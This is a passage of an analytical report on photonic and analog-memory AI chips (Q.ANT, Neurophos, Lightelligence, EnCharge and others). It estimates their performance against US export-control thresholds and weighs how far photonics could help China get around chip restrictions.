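The card is also too slow for the less restrictive US entry 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second. European law could be stricter, because neither the EU's paragraph on "neural network integrated circuits" nor its entry for optical computers has a threshold. The card is a weak example of an optical computer, though, since its beam only crosses two modulators before detection. A German exporter might therefore need a licence to send the card to China, even though it is slower than a laptop's processor.

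At its peak speed, the card would need about half a second to classify one photograph with ResNet-18, a small image network. A language model that used a trillion weights for each word fragment would take more than four minutes per fragment.

The connection to the server may be part of the reason. A link of the kind Q.ANT uses carries about 16 gigabytes per second in each direction. Two 16-bit numbers take up four bytes, so sending a new pair for every multiplication would fill the link at 4 billion multiplications per second, or 8 GOPS at the usual count of two operations per multiplication. Peddie likewise says that performance depends mostly on how efficiently data reaches the optical core. Faster optics in the same slot would help only if the card stored numbers and reused them.

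### The claims and their baselines

Q.ANT has published several much more impressive figures, which use different baselines.

| Date | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Up to 90 times less power per workload, 100 times more data-centre capacity | Conventional hardware |
| November 2025 | Up to 30 times less energy, 50 times higher performance | Digital hardware on complex workloads |
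| March 2026 | 50 times the matrix throughput, 25 times faster ResNet-18, 6 times less energy | Q.ANT's first generation |
| June 2026 | 30 times the energy efficiency, as a target | Classical processors, for matrix operations "at the photonic circuit level" |

The first row comes from insideHPC's *Q.ANT* (2025) and the second from the product launch by Q.ANT (2025). Only the March figures, which Q.ANT (2026) published after tests at the Leibniz centre, are benchmark results. They show rapid progress from a very low starting point, since a fiftieth of 8 GOPS is 160 million operations per second. According to Peddie, the centre's chairman claimed a similar fiftyfold advantage "compared with conventional electronic approaches", but a card with this throughput cannot multiply matrices faster than a modern GPU. The fiftyfold figure most likely comes from the comparison with the first generation.

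The energy claims are also hard to reconcile with the data sheet. At 150 watts, the card performs about 53 million operations per joule, while an H100 performs about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits, some 26,500 times as many. Peddie gives the device's power as 30 watts, which may exclude some of the electronics, but the H100 would still be about 5,300 times more efficient. The June target, reported in Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, applies only to the photonic circuit. The circuit could meet it while the whole card remained far behind, because converters, control logic and data transfer also use power.

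Q.ANT argues more convincingly that counting multiplications undervalues its hardware. One optical element can compute a non-linear function, such as a cosine, that takes a digital chip many steps, and networks built from such functions may need fewer weights. In the company's test, a non-linear network on the card used about 10,000 parameters and 250 million operations to learn an image, while a conventional network on a CPU used twice as many parameters and 670 million operations. The TPP formula doesn't count a cosine, so it could miss some useful work. But even if every operation on the card counted as a thousand ordinary ones, the TPP would be 128, still far below the 1,600 at which either tier of 3A090 can begin.

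### Precision on models of modest size

The bfloat16 format requires at most about eight effective bits from the optics if digital circuits handle the exponents. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction, which together with an implied leading one gives eight significant bits. The TPP formula would still count the card's operations as 16-bit.

In June 2026 Q.ANT ran a diffusion model with 59 million parameters on its photonic card and concluded that accumulating errors do not limit photonic AI computing. The model turns one image into another by repeatedly removing noise. The test is good evidence that the card can run a real network without adaptation, but weaker evidence for the general conclusion, because later passes can correct some of the errors from earlier ones and frontier models are thousands of times larger. In the Q.ANT press release that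 Photonics Online carried, Björn Ommer, who led the research behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, said only that it would be exciting if photonic hardware could run such workloads efficiently and reliably.

The card has also run TiRex, a commercial model that forecasts time series. The software company Daisytuner compiled an object detector for the card from PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework. This work makes the card easier to use and shows that it handles several kinds of network, but it does not change the card's speed.

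### The language model of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Q.ANT showed the NPU Gen 2+ at a supercomputing conference in Chicago. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the processor uses light to perform discrete Fourier transforms. The company used it with an AMD GPU to run what it described as a large language model. The optical transform replaced an attention layer, and the GPU presumably ran the rest of the model.

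A Fourier transform turns a list of N numbers into N new ones, each a sum of all the originals with a different regular pattern of phase shifts. If a chip's geometry gives each light path the right delay, the waves interfere at the outputs to produce every sum in a single pass. The delays are fixed, so there are no weights to load.

Attention also mixes information between words, but it calculates from the text how much each word should influence the others, whereas a Fourier transform mixes words the same way in every text. Researchers at Google tried the same substitution in 2021 with a model called FNet, which kept 92 to 97 percent of the accuracy of BERT, a standard language model of the time, on a set of comprehension tests. The idea is therefore reasonable, though it loses some quality. It suits a chatbot less well, because a plain transform also mixes later words into earlier ones,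 and a model that writes text doesn't have the later words yet. The demonstration shows that a photonic card and a GPU can run a language model together. Whether this saves time or energy depends on the model's size, its accuracy and the time spent moving data between the two.

The TPP formula also leaves unclear how to count the operations in the transform. A hypothetical component that performed a billion 64-point transforms per second would have a TPP of about 520 at 16 bits if regulators treated each transform as multiplication by a 64 × 64 table of complex numbers. A digital chip would use the fast Fourier transform, a shortcut that needs about a twentieth of the multiplications, and counting only those would give a TPP of about 25. A regulator could also argue for a TPP of zero, because the component cannot multiply by any other table.

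Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine the Gen 2 and Gen 2+ processors in the second half of 2027. Peddie reports that the company aims to release a new generation every November, each with a hundredfold gain. From 8 GOPS, two such gains would lead to a TPP of 1,280 and a third to 128,000, close to a Rubin's. If Q.ANT kept to this plan, its processors would go from below every tier to nearly 27 times the threshold in one generation, which would leave regulators little time to react. The February 2026 edition of Q.ANT's data sheet charts its planned processors to 2028 beside milestones in digital chips. The last of these milestones is Nvidia's A100 from 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold.

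So far the plan looks optimistic. The Gen 2+ announcement was about a new kind of operation, and Q.ANT presents its processors as companions to GPUs. Its chief executive, Michael Förtsch, has acknowledged that the return on running language models "remains elusive", in Peddie's words. A buyer who wants to run a language model on such a system still needs a GPU. AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU from 2023, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the existing rules already cover the part of the system that does most of the computing.

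### Neurophos and its metasurface

Patrick Bowen founded Neurophos after a PhD in the laboratory of electrical engineer David Smith at Duke University, according to Duke's *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A to Launch Exaflop-Scale Photonic AI Chips*. The company is based in Austin, Texas. Gates Frontier, Bill Gates's venture firm, led the January 2026 funding round, and the venture arms of Microsoft, Bosch and the Saudi oil company Aramco took part, according to Cooley's *Neurophos Secures $110 Million Series A* (2026).

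Neurophos wants to reduce the area a photonic chip needs for each weight. Lightmatter's four photonic cores take up about 0.02 square millimetres per weight. At that density, a million weights would cover about 21,000 square millimetres, or 26 H100-sized dies. Lithium niobate does not help much, because light usually has to travel through millimetres of it for a practical voltage to have enough effect.

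A metasurface is a flat array of structures, each about the size of a wavelength of light or smaller, whose shapes determine how they reflect or bend light. In a tunable metasurface, a voltage changes the response of each element. The array can be used to multiply a list of numbers by a matrix. Optics spread the beam for each number across one column of elements, and each element reflects a share of the light set by its weight. Other optics collect the light from each row on a detector, which measures the sum. A million elements, each 10 micrometres across, would fit in 100 square millimetres.

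eeNews Europe's *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic AI chips* reports that the planned processor has more than a million micron-scale elements on one chip. Reflectors fold the path of the light so that it enters and leaves on the same plane, which lets Neurophos place the optics on top of an electronic chip, according to xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution*. The company has withheld details of the metasurface itself. The usual way to get a strong effect from such a small element is resonance, in which the light bounces back and forth many times before it leaves. Resonant elements are sensitive to temperature and to small manufacturing errors, so the number of effective bits will be as important as the number of elements.

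Neurophos projects that its processor will deliver up to 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of today's leading chips when running trained models. The new funding is meant to take the processor "from prototype toward data-center-ready systems", according to Converge Digest's *Neurophos Raises $110M Series A for Photonic AI Chips*. Hardware for potential customers to evaluate was due in 2026, with commercial systems to follow, according to *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026). A Microsoft executive praised the approach, but Microsoft's venture fund is an investor.

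### The TPP that Neurophos's claims imply

For a chip with a million elements that each perform one multiply-accumulate per cycle, TPP depends on how often the chip accepts new inputs and on the bit length of those inputs.

| New input lists per second | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP at 4 bits | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 billion | 20,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
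| 50 billion | 100,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |

Even at 600 million lists per second, which is slow for optics, the chip would reach the 4,800 threshold with 4-bit inputs. At 10 billion lists per second with 8-bit inputs, it would slightly exceed a Rubin.

The company's broader claims imply even higher figures. A hundred times the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B200 would give a TPP of 3.6 million. One exaflop, or a million trillion operations per second, would give a TPP of 4 million at 4 bits, about 29 times that of a Rubin. But to reach one exaflop, a single array of a million elements would have to take in 500 billion lists per second, several times faster than the best modulators and converters can run. "Exaflop-scale" must therefore refer to several arrays, to several wavelengths sharing one array, or to a figure that has been rounded up considerably.

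Photon noise would not rule out the fastest row of the table. The earlier estimate was that eight effective bits require about 65,000 photons per reading. A thousand detectors, each taking 50 billion readings per second, would then need about 0.4 watts of light. The laser would have to emit roughly 40 watts if 99 percent of the light is lost on the way.

The energy claim is harder to believe. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts, or about 220 femtojoules per 8-bit operation. A hundredfold improvement would cut that to 2.2 femtojoules. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 elements performs two million operations per cycle with 2,000 conversions, so the whole system could use only 2.2 picojoules per conversion. Converters that handle tens of billions of samples per second typically use more than that, even before counting the laser, memory and digital logic. Larger arrays or lower-resolution converters would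 help, but a tenfold gain seems much more plausible than a hundredfold one.

### Memory and the electronics underneath

Neurophos would almost certainly need HBM to run large models. A million elements hold a million weights at a time, so a model with a trillion weights has to pass through the array in a million parts. At 8 bits per weight, each part is one megabyte. Memory as fast as a Rubin's, at 22 terabytes per second, delivers one part in 45 nanoseconds. In that time, an array running at 10 billion lists per second could process about 450 lists, so it would sit idle part of the time if fewer lists needed the same weights. At 50 billion lists per second, it would need more than 2,000 to stay busy. Ordinary server memory is many times slower, so the array would need correspondingly more.

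An optical chip that depends on HBM is easier to regulate because the US controls that memory separately. A small model that fits in the array, or in fast memory on the electronic chip, would not need HBM, but such models are not why governments control AI chips.

The electronic chip underneath can also affect whether 3A090 applies. On the whole-chip reading, the optical operations count, and the package belongs in the strictest tier at any of the speeds in the table. On the digital-only reading, the result depends on how much arithmetic the electronics do. An array with 1,000 outputs running at 50 billion lists per second produces 50 trillion numbers per second. If the electronics perform just three 16-bit multiply-accumulates on each number, to rescale and combine partial results, the digital part alone has a TPP of 4,800. At 10 billion lists per second, it would have a TPP of 960. A very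 fast optical engine therefore needs digital circuits that could bring the chip under 3A090 on either reading, while a moderately fast one could match a Rubin and stay outside 3A090 on the digital-only reading.

A stacked design would suit a location check better than Q.ANT's plug-in card, because the key could be in the electronic chip directly under the optics. Separating the chip from the optics would probably destroy the device.

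The ambiguity could begin to matter in practice with the first foreign customer. To send evaluation hardware to Saudi Arabia, where one of its investors is based, Neurophos would need a licence if the chip falls under 3A090, but ordinarily not if it falls only under 3A991.p. If a foundry abroad made the chip and shipped it directly, the classification would also determine whether the foreign direct product rule for AI chips applied.

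## Lightelligence and China's photonic computing programme

If a Chinese company designs a chip, has it made in China and sells it to a Chinese data centre, the chip never crosses a border where US officials could demand a licence or a location check. The definition of a processing unit in 3A090 therefore makes little practical difference to such a chip. The effect of export controls depends instead on whether China can build useful photonic computers without the chipmaking equipment, memory and packaging that the United States and its allies restrict.

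CSIS quotes Chen Wenling, a prominent economist at a government-backed think tank in Beijing, who said in 2023 that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". Yao Yang, another prominent economist, at Peking University, predicted that they would eventually make electronic chips obsolete. There is weaker evidence that China's leaders share this optimism. A physicist who specialises in optics addressed a Politburo study session in February 2023, but CSIS calls this highly circumstantial evidence. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 also listed photonics among the fields that should have national laboratories.

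### An American start-up with a Shanghai parent

Lightelligence, one of China's leading photonic computing companies, has disclosed more than most because it is now listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Yichen Shen founded it in 2017, the year he published a paper on running neural networks with interferometers. One of his co-authors, Nicholas Harris, co-founded Lightmatter.

A Cayman Islands holding company owned the whole Lightelligence group until a reorganisation in 2024 made the Shanghai company the parent, according to *歷史、發展及公司架構* (2026), the company history in Lightelligence's listing document. CSIS's description of Lightelligence around the end of 2023 as a US-based company with Chinese funding is out of date. Shareholders before the flotation included Tencent, with about 4 percent, a fund linked to the state-owned operator China Mobile, with just under 4 percent, and several other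 state-controlled funds.

### PACE and the problem it solves

Lightelligence released its Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine (PACE) accelerator in 2021 and published its measurements in *Nature* in April 2025, alongside Lightmatter's paper. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors all work at Lightelligence, describes the accelerator. PACE has a 64 × 64 optical multiplier with more than 16,000 photonic components, bonded to a 28-nanometre control chip. A multiplication takes 3 nanoseconds per cycle and is accurate to 7.61 bits on average.

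Lightelligence's product page for its Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine lists a clock speed of 1 gigahertz and a delay of 150 picoseconds in the optical multiplier. The multiplier therefore accounts for about a twentieth of the 3-nanosecond cycle, and the surrounding electronics presumably take up most of the rest.

PACE is an "incoherent" design, meaning that it represents numbers by the brightness of light and adds up that brightness at the detectors. The interferometer meshes described earlier depend instead on the light's exact phase. Liu and colleagues report that the incoherent design makes PACE easier to calibrate and less sensitive to temperature.

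The paper's main test was not a neural network but the Ising problem, which comes from the physics of magnets. It involves a set of spins, each of which is +1 or −1. A number J_ij says how strongly spins i and j prefer to match, and the task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy:

E = −½ × (the sum of J_ij·s_i·s_j over all i and j)

With 64 spins there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, too many to try one by one. PACE multiplies the current arrangement by the table of J values, uses the result to update the spins, and repeats. It adds controlled noise to keep the search from getting stuck in a mediocre solution. Many practical problems can take this form, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

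Each pass depends on the one before, so the speed of the search depends on the delay of a single small multiplication. This suits PACE much better than a GPU, which typically needs a few microseconds just to start a calculation, about a thousand times as long as a PACE cycle. A 64 × 64 table also leaves nearly all of a GPU's multipliers idle. Liu and colleagues put PACE's advantage over commercial GPUs at two orders of magnitude. That is believable for this task but is weak evidence about AI performance, because a large neural network has many calculations that can run in parallel, and its speed depends on total throughput.

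PACE has very low throughput. At one new input vector per nanosecond, it performs 64² × 10⁹, or about 4.1 trillion, multiply-accumulates per second. At 8 bits, that gives a TPP of about 66, but the real figure may be lower because Physics World describes the input vectors as binary.

### PACE 2 and Hummingbird

The second generation, PACE 2, came out in March 2025 as a card for ordinary servers. Lightelligence's *PACE 2* lists a 128 × 128 optical matrix with 4-bit inputs, a 1-gigahertz clock and 32 trillion operations per second from the optics. The card's electronic chip has its own tensor unit, which also performs 32 trillion operations per second and accepts 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

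| Part of PACE 2 | Operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical multiplier | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| Electronic tensor unit, if the figure is for 8-bit numbers | 32 | 8 | 256 |
| Whole card | | | 384 |

On these figures, the conventional electronics contribute twice as much to the card's TPP as the optics. The total is 8 percent of the 4,800 threshold and a little over a third of Lightmatter's 1,050. Matching the TPP of one Nvidia Rubin would take about 365 cards. A more relevant comparison for a Chinese buyer is Huawei's Ascend 910C, a digital chip with a TPP of about 12,500, which would take about 33 cards to match.

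The card would also have trouble reaching its peak speed on data sent from the server. At that speed, it takes in 128 four-bit inputs per nanosecond, or 64 gigabytes per second, which is twice what its connection can carry in one direction. To reach that speed, it has to reuse data already on the card.

Lightelligence markets PACE 2 for financial trading, chip design software, image recognition and industrial inspection. Each of these could benefit from low delay or a small matrix. Optical operations per second grew fourfold in the four years from PACE to PACE 2, less than frontier training compute has been growing in a single year.

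Hummingbird, which the company presented in 2023, uses light to carry data but does its arithmetic electronically, though it is often grouped with these processors. According to CSIS, its optical network connects digital circuits that TSMC makes at 28 nanometres. CSIS adds that the company claimed better latency and efficiency than competitors but did not publish the measurements. Hummingbird raises no question of definition under 3A090 because its processing units are clearly digital.

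### What Lightelligence sells

Lightelligence's public filings are much more modest than its product launches. Its *風險因素* (2026), the risk chapter of the listing document, states that its optical computing products have not yet reached mass production. Its interconnect products reached mass production only in 2024. The company listed under a Hong Kong rule for specialist technology firms, in the category for those not yet commercial.

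Lightelligence had revenue of 106 million yuan and a loss of 1.34 billion yuan in 2025, according to a summary attached to Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Interconnect accounted for 79.2 percent of the revenue, so the company has shifted towards interconnect, much as Lightmatter has.

Lightelligence's prospectus, *全球發售* (2026), issued under its Chinese name, Shanghai Xizhi Technology, offered 13.8 million shares at up to HK$183.20 each, or up to about HK$2.5 billion in all. On the first morning of trading, in late April 2026, the shares reached HK$847.50, which valued the company at HK$77.9 billion (about $10 billion), according to TrendForce. An analyst told China Daily (2026) that the company had yet to generate meaningful revenue and that investors were betting on large earnings later.

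Lightelligence's optical computing revenue is growing from a very low base. In *曦智科技上市后首次半年报*, which covers the company's first results after listing, Yang (杨, 2026) reports optical computing revenue of 19.1 million yuan in the first half of 2026, up from 4.6 million a year earlier, and interconnect revenue of 60.7 million. If all the computing revenue came from PACE 2 cards at 50,000 yuan each, which is only a guess at the price, the company sold about 380 of them in six months. Their combined TPP would be roughly that of one Rubin. At a tenth of that price, the company would have sold ten times as many cards, with a combined TPP of about ten Rubins.

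The company's interconnects may matter sooner. *業務* (2026), the business chapter of Lightelligence's listing document, reports that they are running in three clusters of about a thousand GPUs each. In March 2026, Lightelligence announced an optically linked system with partners including Biren, a Chinese GPU designer that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2023.

### The Shanghai laboratory

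In June 2026 Lightelligence and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* cites a Shanghai newspaper that called the laboratory China's first platform for universities and industry to work together on photonic computing. The laboratory will work on chip architectures, silicon photonics, optical components, algorithms and commercial applications.

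City officials said they had coordinated funding for the laboratory from several science and technology programmes, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026). The article also mentions a reported $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run largely on domestic chips by 2028. Given the present state of photonic computing, nearly all of those chips will have to be digital.

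Zou Weiwen, the laboratory's director and a professor of photonics at the university, called optical computing an important route to more computing power but said the field faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and lacks mature software and algorithms. These obstacles suggest a long research programme more than a quick way around the chip controls.

### Measurements and headlines

Chinese universities have reported far more striking figures for their photonic chips than Lightelligence has. A reviewer of the PACE paper, quoted in Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026), remarked that researchers in this field often make optimistic inferences about large systems from small demonstrations. That caution applies to several of the best-known results.

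Taichi, a photonic chip that a team at Tsinghua University described in *Science* in 2024, combines fixed structures that spread light in a chosen pattern with a smaller number of adjustable interferometers. In the laboratory, it sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 classes with 91.89 percent accuracy. The paper reports an energy efficiency of 160 trillion operations per second per watt, which is about 110 times that of an H100 at 16 bits and under 60 times at 8 bits. Chinese media credited a later version, Taichi II, with about a thousand times the efficiency of an H100, a claim that the trade publication All About Industries calls difficult to verify. That advantage is also about ten times what the first chip's figure implies at 16 bits.

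LightGen, a chip from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua, followed in *Science* in December 2025. It generates and edits images with more than two million "photonic neurons" on about 136 square millimetres. The team measured speed and energy efficiency more than a hundred times better than leading digital chips on its image tasks, even with slow input devices. Chinese reports also cited ten million times the speed and a hundred million times the efficiency, but those figures were calculated for a system that nobody has built, in which the input devices never slow the chip down.

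If the baseline is an Nvidia A100, as news reports said, a chip ten million times as fast would outperform the entire Colossus 2 data centre. The comparison mainly shows that operation counts are a poor measure of what this kind of hardware can do. Many of the neurons in such chips are tiny structures whose effect on light is fixed when the chip is made. Each is counted as doing arithmetic whenever light passes through it, but a user cannot load a different model's weights into it. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about optical networks of this type, which they consider best suited to specific image-processing tasks. A language model needs billions of weights that its developer can change.

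The same caution applies to ACCEL, an earlier Tsinghua chip. CSIS reports the claim that it was 3,000 times faster and 4 million times more energy-efficient than a top GPU in certain vision tasks. One of those tasks was to sort photographs into just three categories.

Meteor-1, from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, looks closer to a general accelerator. It handles more than a hundred data streams at once in different colours of light, and its designers give a peak of 2,560 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits that would be a TPP of about 20,500, more than an H100's. But if such a chip used each input in 16 multiplications, it would have to take in 80 trillion numbers per second to reach that peak. At one byte each, that is nearly four times the rate at which a Rubin reads its memory. The optics could therefore reach the peak only with electronics that would be very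 hard to build.

### What mature factories can and cannot make

The argument that photonics gets around the lithography controls is partly right. The light in these chips has a wavelength of more than a thousand nanometres, and the waveguides that carry it are usually several hundred nanometres wide, so a factory gains little by printing them with the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that China cannot buy. Lightmatter's photonic parts are made with a 90-nanometre process, and the Chinese foundry SMIC made ACCEL at 180 nanometres, according to CSIS.

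In 2020 Shen told a conference in Suzhou that photonics would let his company get the effect of 7-nanometre chips from 28-nanometre electronics. The listing document makes a narrower claim, describing only the optical computing units as less constrained by the manufacturing process.

| Part | What it needs | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Waveguides and modulators | Old processes, 90 to 180 nanometres | Strong, with a pilot line in Wuxi since 2024 and about 42 percent of world capacity in thin-film lithium niobate |
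| Converters and control circuits | 28 nanometres is enough at PACE's speed | Can make them |
| Digital logic for the remaining steps | 12 nanometres in Lightmatter's package | Can make 7-nanometre chips, at high cost |
| High-bandwidth memory, for large models | Specialised memory factories and stacking | A bottleneck |
| Packaging | Dense vertical connections between chips | A bottleneck for advanced AI chips |
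| Very fast laser chips, mainly for links | Specialised materials | Domestic share of about 4 percent |

The figures for lithium niobate and lasers come from All About Industries. The shortage of fast lasers affects interconnect more than processors, because a processor's laser can shine steadily while modulators switch the light.

The main problem with converters is their energy use. A 28-nanometre chip can convert tens of billions of samples per second, but it uses more power than a newer one would. PACE and PACE 2 avoid this problem by running at 1 gigahertz, which is also why their throughput is low. If a Chinese company raised the clock speed tenfold, older electronics would use up much of the energy that the optics saved.

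The argument is weakest on digital logic. By the estimate given earlier, Lightmatter's package has a TPP of 1,050 and contains about 1,400 square millimetres of 12-nanometre digital chips, which gives 0.75 per square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, an all-digital 7-nanometre chip, has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, or about 6 per square millimetre. At Lightmatter's ratio, a photonic computer needs about eight times as much digital silicon as an A100 for the same TPP. Larger meshes would improve the ratio, but with present designs, photonics would increase China's need for fairly advanced logic chips.

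Memory and packaging are just as hard to avoid. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, names logic, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips. A photonic processor for large models would need all three. PACE 2 already relies on vertical connections through silicon, and Liu and colleagues expect denser packaging of that kind to drive further progress.

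China already has another way around the EUV ban. Since 2022, SMIC has sold 7-nanometre chips made by exposing each critical layer several times on older immersion lithography machines. The process is expensive, and Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre version. They still expect China's machines to be able to print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If these were all 910Cs, matching 1 percent of them would take about 260,000 PACE 2 cards.

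Photonic processors compete with Huawei's chips for Chinese customers, money and packaging capacity, and are currently far behind. Separately, Peking University and others are developing analog memory chips in an attempt to do more with older factories.

### The response in Washington

Based on evidence from 2023, CSIS concluded that photonics could give China a partial path to leading-edge performance. It warned Washington not to assume that lacking the best machines would permanently limit Chinese chipmaking, but judged that real optical computers were possibly years, if not decades, away. The hardware published since then supports that caution about timing. PACE 2 and the Lightmatter processor run real models, but neither comes close to a current GPU.

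In 2024, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department about China's work on silicon photonics. Two years later, the AI chip entry still had no clause for photonic processors.

Such a clause would do little to stop China from making its own chips, but it could affect Chinese orders to foreign foundries. Lightelligence has used one such foundry, TSMC, for Hummingbird. The foundry presumption of January 2025 covers chips made at 16 nanometres or below, so an ordinary 28-nanometre control chip does not trigger it, however fast the optics it drives. If 3A090 clearly counted optical operations, the United States would have firmer grounds to stop a foundry in Taiwan from making a complete high-speed photonic processor for a Chinese customer. It would have less power to block an order for the control chip alone, and Lightelligence could probably take that order to SMIC, which also makes 28-nanometre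 chips.

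## Analog memory chips: EnCharge, Mythic, IBM and Peking University

Analog chips that compute inside memory have come closer to an export threshold than any photonic processor on sale. EnCharge AI, a California company, advertises about 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its EN100 laptop chip. That gives the chip a TPP of about 1,600, the lowest figure at which 3A090 can apply. Whether these chips could run frontier models depends less on speed than on how many weights they can hold and how easily they can replace those weights. The competing memory types differ greatly in both.

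### Capacitors, flash and resistive cells

EnCharge's chips use separate components to store weights and add up products. SRAM cells, the fast memory found in every processor, hold each weight as ordinary bits, and small capacitors add the products as charge. In its November slides, EnCharge AI (2025) contrasts this with designs that add currents through the memory cells, which vary from one to the next and respond nonlinearly. The slides describe the arrays as "optimized for compute (not for storage)". SRAM takes up a lot of area, so most of a large model has to be stored on other chips.

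In the other designs, the cell that stores a weight also multiplies by it. Mythic, another American company, traps charge in flash cells like those in a USB stick, and the charge sets how much current a cell passes. IBM uses phase-change memory, in which heat makes a tiny spot of material more crystalline or more glassy, changing its conductance. Peking University uses resistive memory, in which a voltage alters a conducting path through a thin oxide layer.

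| Chip and date | Weights held in | Peak operations per second (trillions) | Precision | Weights on the chip | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100, 2025 | SRAM | 200 | 8 bits | A small part of a large model | Laptops, workstations |
| Mythic first generation, 2021 | Flash | 25 | 8 bits | About 80 million | Cameras, drones |
| IBM 64-core chip, 2023 | Phase-change cells | 63 | 8-bit inputs and outputs, about 4 effective bits per weight | 4.2 million | Research |
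| Peking University solver, 2025 | Resistive cells | Not comparable | 3 bits per cell, 24 bits after correction | About a million cells | Research, with wireless base stations in view |

At 8 bits, Mythic's chip has a TPP of 200 and IBM's about 500, both well below the TPP thresholds in 3A090. *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall*, a page by Mythic's investor DCVC, gives the speed used to calculate Mythic's TPP and reports that each chip has nearly 20,000 analog-to-digital converters.

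### Classifying the EN100

EnCharge AI rated the EN100 at "200+" trillion operations per second in its May 2025 launch release. At exactly 200, the chip's TPP is 200 × 8 = 1,600, the minimum at which 3A090 can cover it. Between 1,600 and 2,400, coverage depends on performance density, and therefore on die area, which is not in the release.

| Die area (mm²) | Density at a TPP of 1,600 | If sold for data centres | If not |
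|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10.7 | Strictest tier | Outside |
| 300 | 5.3 | Second tier | Outside |
| 550 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

The tier boundaries are at die areas of 270 and 500 square millimetres. The laptop version of EnCharge's EN100 is an M.2 card, which is usually 22 millimetres wide, too narrow for a square die of 500 square millimetres. The actual die is probably well under 270 square millimetres. EnCharge has demonstrated its arrays at 16 nanometres, so the die area would normally count. A data-centre version of the EN100 would therefore probably belong in the strictest tier.

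The EN100 qualifies for the exemption for chips not meant for data centres, because its TPP is below 4,800 and EnCharge sells it for laptops, workstations and edge devices. EnCharge also says it serves customers "from edge-to-cloud", but that description is probably too general to disqualify this chip. A server product built on the same silicon could fall outside the exemption.

EnCharge's workstation card has four of these processors and reaches about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of 8,000. But BIS scores each chip separately, and each one reaches about 250 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,000. If EnCharge put all four in one package, BIS might well score them together, and the exemption would no longer apply.

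All of this assumes that the analog arrays count. EnCharge AI's product page, *EN100*, lists a floating-point unit and a small RISC-V processor on the chip, so the chip has at least one digital processing unit. Its TPP is 1,600 if 3A090 is read to count the whole chip, and probably far lower if it is read to count only the digital parts. Even on the second reading, BIS could argue that the arrays are partly digital. In published designs from the Princeton group of Naveen Verma, EnCharge's chief executive, digital logic in each cell multiplies single bits and only the addition is analog.

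### Efficient arithmetic, slow memory

Matching the TPP of one Nvidia Rubin would take 88 EN100s, which would draw about 730 watts at 8.25 watts each. An Nvidia B200 performs about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt and the EN100 about 24 trillion, so on paper the EN100 is about five times as efficient. That is far better than Lightmatter or Q.ANT has achieved with a complete device.

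The advantage shrinks when the calculation includes more of the machine. EnCharge's slides list 150 trillion operations per watt for the multiplying circuits alone at 16 nanometres. The product page lists up to 40 for the processor cores, and the laptop card reaches 24. The title of a talk listed by IBM Research, *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency*, describes the same problem.

Memory bandwidth limits the chip further. EnCharge advertises up to 128 gigabytes of ordinary low-power memory with 272 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Those figures probably belong to the four-processor card, which would leave each chip with 68 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a language model with eight billion 8-bit weights could generate at most eight or nine word fragments per second for one user. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip would have to use each weight it reads about 1,500 times,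 compared with about 400 for a Rubin. Bandwidth this low is reasonable for a laptop but a serious weakness in a data centre, where the 88 chips together would have little more than a quarter of a Rubin's memory bandwidth.

### Language models on noisy cells

Flash, phase-change and resistive chips can avoid that bottleneck by keeping every weight in place, but their cells are less precise. IBM has done much of the research on whether language models tolerate the resulting errors.

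*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) added noise, modelled on measurements from the 64-core chip, to two models running on GPUs. The average score of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, fell from 70.0 to 62.0 over nine benchmarks. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.9 to 58.5, presumably because one wrong step spoils a whole solution.

The team then adapted each model by having it generate 20 billion tokens of text. They trained a copy to reproduce the original's predictions on that text while adding random errors to the copy's weights. They also clipped unusually large weights, which would otherwise confine the rest to a small part of each cell's range. Phi-3-mini recovered to 66.2 on average and 71.4 in mathematics. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B ended at 40.9, down from 45.5 without noise. These accuracies are roughly what digital models with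 4-bit weights achieve. Adapting Phi-3-mini took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours, so an analog chip of this kind still depends on GPUs to prepare its models.

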